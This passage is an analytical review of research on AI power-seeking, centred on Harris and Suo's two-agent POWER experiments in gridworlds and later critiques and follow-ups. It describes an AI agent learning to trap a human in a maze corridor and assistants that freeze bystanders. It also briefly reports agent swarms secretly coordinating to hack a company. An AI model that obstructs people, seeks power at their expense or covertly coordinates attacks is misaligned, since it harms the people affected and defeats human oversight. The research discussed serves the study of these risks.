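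The explanation depends on each reward belonging to a joint state. Harris and Suo note in a footnote to Part 3 that whenever A moves to another cell, H faces a completely new set of rewards for the cells around it. It is as if a person's enjoyment of sitting in the kitchen changed at random whenever someone else in the house changed rooms. The two reward functions are statistically independent, but each depends partly on where the other agent is.

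If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and the agents could still pass through each other, neither could affect the other. Each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position. Since every position of H occurs once with every position of A, the POWER correlation would be exactly zero, whatever the discount factor. The negative correlation on the small grid therefore applies to agents whose goals involve each other's positions. Such goals aren't absurd, since people often care about what others are doing. But "independent goals" suggests agents with no interest in each other, and Harris and Suo did not test those.

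### The maze, with and without contact

For Part 3, Harris and Suo moved both agents to the maze, which has 31 open cells and therefore 961 joint states. They kept the reward functions independent throughout and added a second version in which the agents could not occupy the same cell. That rule leaves 930 joint states and gives the agents a way to obstruct each other. The POWER correlations were:

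| Discount factor | Overlap allowed | Overlap forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four are negative. For the short-sighted agents that were allowed to overlap, the heat maps largely match the calculation above. H's POWER was highest when H was at a junction and A was at a dead end, and A's POWER depended almost entirely on A's own position.

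For short-sighted agents, forbidding overlap weakened the negative correlation between the two agents' POWER, from −0.54 to −0.45. When the agents are next to each other, each can block one of the other's moves, so both have less POWER, and joint states that are bad for both pull the correlation upwards. In the pair of joint states described above, A's corridor cell is next to H. Forbidding overlap cut H's POWER with A in the corridor from 0.680 to 0.640, but barely changed it with A at the junction (0.653 to 0.651). A's POWER also dipped when H was beside it. Harris and Suo described the agents as collaborating to avoid each other. The agents share an interest in keeping apart, but they don't coordinate, since H's policy was fixed before A learned anything.

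For far-sighted agents, the number fell instead, from −0.32 to −0.45. The heat maps show that this was because A could trap H in a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze. When H was in one of two cells there and A was two steps from being able to block the way out, H's POWER was unusually low and A's was at its highest anywhere in the maze.

Harris and Suo showed that this option is valuable to A but didn't explain why trapping a human would help an AI with an unrelated goal. The reason may be that A's reward depends on H's position as well as its own, so being able to hold H in place presumably gives A more control over which joint states it ends up in. If A's reward depended only on its own cell, trapping H would be useful only for keeping H out of A's way.

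While trying different discount factors, Harris and Suo noticed that signs of the trap appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above 0.9. At lower discount factors, positions near the corridor's exit didn't visibly increase A's POWER. The sudden change surprised them, and they proposed looking for similar ones elsewhere. They reported it anecdotally, without data, so it isn't clear how sharp the change was or whether other mazes would produce it.

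The trap is the sequence's most convincing example of an AI gaining at a human's expense. The obstruction is physical, the map shows how it works, and H loses freedom in a way people would recognize. But the example comes from a handful of joint states in one maze. The POWER correlation counts all 930 joint states equally, including many that the trained agents might rarely visit, so it can't show how often A would use the trap.

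Part 1 suggested that far-sighted agents would compete more because they value the same few central places. If so, the effect was too weak to show up in the table's four correlations. With overlap allowed, the far-sighted agents were less misaligned than the short-sighted ones (−0.32 against −0.54), even though their POWER was concentrated near the centre. This may be because two agents that can stand in the same cell don't have to compete for it. With overlap forbidden, the two correlations were equal. Misalignment among far-sighted agents rose when overlap was forbidden, but the rise came with the trap in a remote corridor, not with a struggle over the centre.

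### Stated limits and the POWERplay code

Harris and Suo called their results existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, a small handful from hundreds of experiments. They thought instrumental misalignment-by-default was fairly robust but said they could be wrong, which "would be good news". Most of all, they wanted to find settings where it doesn't occur, since those might hold clues to solving the alignment problem.

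Several of their choices could have affected the results. They drew rewards uniformly and independently for every state, whereas real rewards are sparser and often follow power laws, with a few very large values and many small ones. They modeled physical interaction by forbidding overlap, the simplest option they could think of. They always trained H against an A that moved at random. In early tests, training H against an A with a fixed, predictable policy tended to leave H more vulnerable once A had learned to exploit it, but they published no data on this. For further work, they don't suggest testing rewards that depend only on an agent's own cell, although this would remove the effect completely when agents can overlap.

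Ten days after Part 3, Gladstone AI released POWERplay, Python code that estimates POWER for one agent or for the human-AI pair. It runs on an ordinary computer and can reproduce any figure in the sequence. Users can also design their own environments and policies. The download is about 500 MB because it includes finished results for comparison. Gladstone wanted a graduate student with some Python experience to be able to start reproducing the experiments within an hour and have new results within a week.

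## How the posts were received, and work on power-seeking since 2022

The 2022 sequence drew modest attention on the forums where it appeared. LessWrong's index page for *Power Seeking (AI)* lists Part 1 with 33 points from readers' votes and four comments, and the POWERplay announcement with 29 points and no comments. For comparison, Turner's post about *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* has 172 points. The index doesn't list Parts 2 and 3, although they contain all the experiments with two agents. The Towards Data Science podcast also devoted an episode to the research.

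In Part 1, Harris thanks Turner and Vladimir Mikulik for advice and for reviewing drafts, and says a comment by David Xu inspired the work. This may be the comment Harris later recommended to a reader, in which Xu discusses mobility in chess as a measure of instrumental value. The sequence seems to have had little direct influence on later research, which usually cites Turner's papers instead.

### Readers' questions and Harris's answers

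One reader of Part 1 doubted that having power means having many options. In the reader's example, Fred wants to buy a used car, and both he and the seller would accept any price from $5,000 to $10,000. If Fred publicly and verifiably commits to paying no more than $5,000, the seller's best move is to accept $5,000, so Fred gets a better deal by giving up options.

Harris answered that whether this kind of sacrifice is worthwhile depends on the context, and pointed to the trap in Part 3. To hold H in the dead-end corridor, A has to stand at its entrance, which limits A's own movements. Harris interpreted the heat map as showing that A would rather keep its options open than block H, but still values being able to block H. Similarly, being able to make a commitment can be valuable even when making it isn't.

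Fred's case is a better argument against counting options than against POWER, which measures how much reward an agent can get. An agent alone in its environment can never get more reward by losing a move, but an agent that shares its environment can if the other agent responds to the loss in a way that helps it, as the car seller does.

The same reader argued that babies should have more power than adults, since life is finite and every decision closes off some possibilities. Harris agreed, and suggested testing this with an agent that enters an inescapable "death" state after a fixed number of turns. But he may have conceded too much, because POWER discounts distant options. Suppose a life consists of 20 turns of childhood without any choices, 50 turns in which the agent can pick the best of nine states, and then death. With uniform rewards, a turn of childhood or death is worth 0.5 on average,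 and a free turn is worth 0.9. For a discount factor of 0.99:

POWER at birth = 0.5 + 0.4 × (γ²⁰ − γ⁷⁰) ≈ 0.63

POWER at the end of childhood = 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − γ⁵⁰) ≈ 0.66

The baby and the adult have the same 50 free turns ahead, but the baby has to wait for them, so the adult has more POWER. If the agent could choose freely from birth, its POWER would start at 0.70 and fall throughout its life, as the reader expected.

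The reader's last example was a paperclip maximizer, an imagined superintelligence that only wants to make paperclips. The reader asked why POWER should be averaged over many goals, since such a machine might be useless for any other purpose and still be powerful in the ordinary sense. Harris described two phases. The machine first accumulates POWER, perhaps by turning the Earth into computing hardware, which would be equally useful for making thumbtacks or safety pins. It then uses that POWER to make paperclips and ends up with no POWER left. He suggested testing this by plotting an agent's POWER along its path.

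"None" can't be literally true on the scale Harris used, where even an agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 0.5. On his grids, the decline would barely show for a far-sighted agent, which can still walk anywhere after reaching its favourite cell. His answer also leaves out that the machine is good at only one thing. POWER can't describe such a machine, because POWER is defined for an agent that plans optimally for whichever goal it draws.

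Another reader asked whether instrumental convergence implies the natural abstractions thesis, which says that different minds tend to use the same concepts to describe the world. If many agents benefit from being near the centre of an area, they will all need some concept of distance from the centre. Harris thought this was right, since an accurate model of the world helps with most goals.

Harris admitted more serious limits in response to questions about the two-agent definition. A reader imagined two agents that want to build the same house but can't see each other's reasoning. Each might protect itself and gather resources in case the other gets the house wrong, and eventually they might fight. Harris replied that his model is of little use for this case, because A knows H's policy perfectly and H never considers that a trained A might exist. The perfect POWER correlation he found for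 identical goals is based on the actual value of the joint states to each agent, whereas the house-builders could fight because of mistaken beliefs about each other.

Another reader asked about chess, where pieces in the centre seem to give a player power even though both players' only terminal goal is to win. Harris conceded that his definition isn't much use here either, since it would turn the game into a human playing a superintelligent AI. He suspected that if one player moved at random and the other had varied goals about which pieces to keep, high-POWER positions would be those with many available moves. When a reader pointed out that AI might not have such a large speed advantage over people in the short term, Harris agreed that the setting was useful for the limit case but not for the transition to it.

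### Turner's own reservations

Turner came to regard the original theorems as misleading about AI safety, though not mathematically wrong, and added disclaimers to the 2019 paper. In his later view, the paper treats the reward function as what the agent wants and assumes that agents act optimally. In practice, reward is mostly a signal for adjusting a network's parameters, and the trained network may not aim at reward at all.

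Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, had made a similar criticism in an early exchange with Turner. Ngo argued that a randomly initialized network trained on a random reward function would probably get stuck early and never develop anything like a goal. An optimal policy for the real world would require infinite computation, and Ngo compared such a policy to a cheat sheet rather than a skill. Turner replied that physicists also start with simplified models, such as spherical cows, and then add the differences that matter. He later wrote that Ngo had been right and that ignoring the point had made his own work much less useful.

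The follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, covers decision-makers, ranging from optimal to random, whose choices can be redirected by changing a parameter such as a goal. Harris's experiments don't include this extension. His POWER values describe optimal agents, which no current training method would reliably produce, though this doesn't make the values wrong.

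In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner (2026) argues more generally that the environment alone can't produce instrumental convergence. It also depends on the AI's "psychology", by which he means anything that affects how the AI computes its next action. He gives the example of a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to a room of apples and the other to a room of bananas. Someone in the hallway can't have both fruits, but the building doesn't determine which they choose. Similarly, if the safe plans for a task are less likely to succeed than the dangerous ones, an AI that only maximizes its chance of success may choose a dangerous plan, while one with a reliable safety constraint will choose a safe plan and fail more often.

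One reader replied that counting possibilities can still be informative, and gave the example of someone closing a partition between two gas containers. That person could in principle use very fast devices to trap nearly all the gas on one side, but the reader argued that the best simple explanation of why this won't happen is that so few arrangements of the particles have nearly all of them on one side. The reader left open whether AI plans resemble the gas. Turner disagreed somewhat, and maintained that the explanation must include how an AI comes to select its plans.

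Harris's results fit Turner's argument, since the POWER correlation depends on which reward functions the experimenter draws as well as on the maze.

### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, raises five objections to using power-seeking theorems to argue that AI could permanently disempower humanity. He argues that many of the theorems prove something other than what those arguments need, and that some of the threats they identify have easy technical fixes. He also says the theorems leave out the choices designers would make, assume agents that lack moral understanding or motivation, and treat machines clever enough to defeat humanity as simple reward-maximizers.

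Thorstad (2026) develops the case further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, arguing that even if power helps agents with many different goals, they won't necessarily pursue it, or pursue enough of it to disempower humanity. Money helps with most human goals, yet few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

Harris also measured only how much a position helps an agent. To conclude that the agents compete, he and Suo need the further argument that Thorstad asks for.

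Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues offer no extended argument for their conjecture about agents taking resources at others' expense. Harris and Suo tested a small version of this question in the sequence, though Thorstad doesn't cite them. Their trap offers some support for the conjecture, but it is very far from the permanent disempowerment of a species.

Thorstad's most inventive objection replaces Turner's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that each stand for something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most shuffled reward functions favour going there. Turner could accept this, but then the threat has an easy solution. Or he could say that a sophisticated agent would see all sheep-counting as much the same, but then counting states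 isn't a good way to predict that an agent will avoid shutdown.

The objection also applies to POWER. If Dreamland has 99 states, and the agent can stay in any of them or move to any other in one step, its POWER there is 99/100 with the independent uniform rewards that Harris used, compared with 0.5 in a single dead state. But if all 99 states always have the same reward, because the agent is just counting sheep in each of them, its POWER in Dreamland is also 0.5. So a map of POWER depends on how the experimenter divides the world into states and whether those states get independent rewards.

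Thorstad also argues that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about what it will do. A person might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more bad shuffles but doesn't make them more likely. Harris's averages also give every arrangement of rewards equal weight, although training might favour some goals over others.

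I find this more convincing than Thorstad's evidence that language models would avoid extreme plans. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up its research. It refused for sensible moral reasons. But an answer to a hypothetical is weak evidence about how a model will act during a long task with real obstacles.

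### Tarsney's partial defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to preserve what is true in the thesis without relying on reinforcement learning. He models agents that maximize expected utility in a finite decision tree. At each point, an agent has a set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) that it can bring about. An option gives more power if it leads to a larger set, for instance one that includes every lottery available under the alternative. Under suitable definitions, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the option with more power.

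But many pairs of options can't be ranked this way. In one of Tarsney's examples, with the number of outcomes set at four, an agent can do one of two things:

- Eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely.
- Raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

An easy-to-please agent, which values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0, should eliminate the bad outcome. That gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 5/6 if it makes one of the good outcomes more likely. A hard-to-please agent, which values only one outcome at 1, should make that outcome more likely, which gives it 1/2, compared with 1/3 if it eliminates a bad outcome.

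POWER avoids such gaps because the researcher chooses a distribution of goals. Under the uniform distribution Harris used, the two options above happen to tie, each averaging exactly 0.6. A distribution with more easy-to-please agents would favour elimination, and one with more hard-to-please agents would favour raising a probability. Harris and Suo warned that real rewards are often sparse, which makes agents hard to please, so their uniform draws may rank positions differently than realistic goals would.

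Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would want such power, unless it already expects to do well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. In a world where nobody can get close to absolute power, and seeking power is risky, the thesis may predict little. Harris's grids are worlds of this kind, because A can't control everything that H does.

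Tarsney does not settle when one agent's power comes at another's expense, but gives an example in which it doesn't. If everyone in a group ordering pizza would go along with any suggestion, then each person has absolute power over the toppings. Harris's sequence explored the same question on small grids.

### Measuring power among several agents

In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) ask what happens to bystanders when an AI assistant helps someone else. They place the assistant on a grid with a user and a bystander, who each walk towards a goal cell that moves once they reach it. Boxes can block their way, and the assistant can move the boxes.

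Their measure, effective empowerment, is how much a person's actions determine where they end up a few steps later. If someone is equally likely to choose any of four actions, and each leads to a different state, their empowerment is 2 bits. If all four lead to the same state, it is zero. The assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less empowerment than they would with an assistant that acts at random.

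The revised version, which Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, covers 400 randomly generated 5x5 layouts, 100 for each type of assistant. The researchers trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered:

| Assistant's abilities | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
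|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because that wouldn't help the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that assistants trained to infer the user's goal treat the bystander's movements as noise and freeze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistants already expect the bystander to move at random, so they have less reason to freeze it.

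When it maximized the user's empowerment, the assistant with the most ways to harm the bystander did so in the fewest layouts (27 per cent), so greater capability didn't always make things worse. Training an assistant to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment helped many bystanders, but it significantly reduced the user's reward.

This design avoids the main weakness of Harris's. The user and the bystander each care only about reaching their own goal cell, so the harm comes from physical obstruction, as in Harris's trap, and not from rewards that change whenever someone else moves. However, the assistant is serving a user, not seeking power for its own goals, so the results don't show that AIs with unrelated goals would compete with people. Yang and colleagues cite Turner but not Harris.

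Other researchers want to make human power the AI's objective. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that AI systems "softly" maximize a combined measure of people's power, which means favouring actions that score higher without always taking the top one. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive such a measure from a list of desirable properties, along with some pragmatic choices. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the discounted probability C that the person would achieve it, given how people really behave. The person's power is then

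I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals, and the suggested value of ζ is 2, which favours reliable options. Ignoring delays, someone who can achieve either of two goals with certainty has 1 bit of power, while someone with a 50 per cent chance of achieving each of four goals has 0 bits.

The formula for combining people's power gives the most weight to those who have the least. With its inequality parameter set to 1, two people with 3 bits of power each get a combined score of 2. If one has 5 bits and the other has 1, the score is 0.9. This weighting responds to the problem that Yang and colleagues found, since an assistant with this objective would lower its score by trapping a bystander.

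Unlike Harris, Heitzig and Potham use a model of human behaviour that can include mistakes and social norms. They predict that their objective would lead an AI to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They base this prediction on an analysis of stylized situations and leave experiments to a companion paper. Their discussion of related work mentions Turner's research but not Harris's.

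### Evidence from language models

Harris's claim is about how much positions are worth to agents, whereas recent evidence about language models is about how groups of agents behave. Anthropic (2026) tested teams of AI agents working towards a common goal and found that they reached less ethical but more effective solutions. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, and concludes that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups. These findings show that trained models can harm outsiders while pursuing a task, which makes Harris's general worry more credible. But the agents were cooperating with each other, and their goals weren't drawn at random, so the findings can't confirm that independent goals lead to conflict by default. A closer test would give two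 agents unrelated tasks in a shared environment and measure how much each one's success reduces what the other could achieve.
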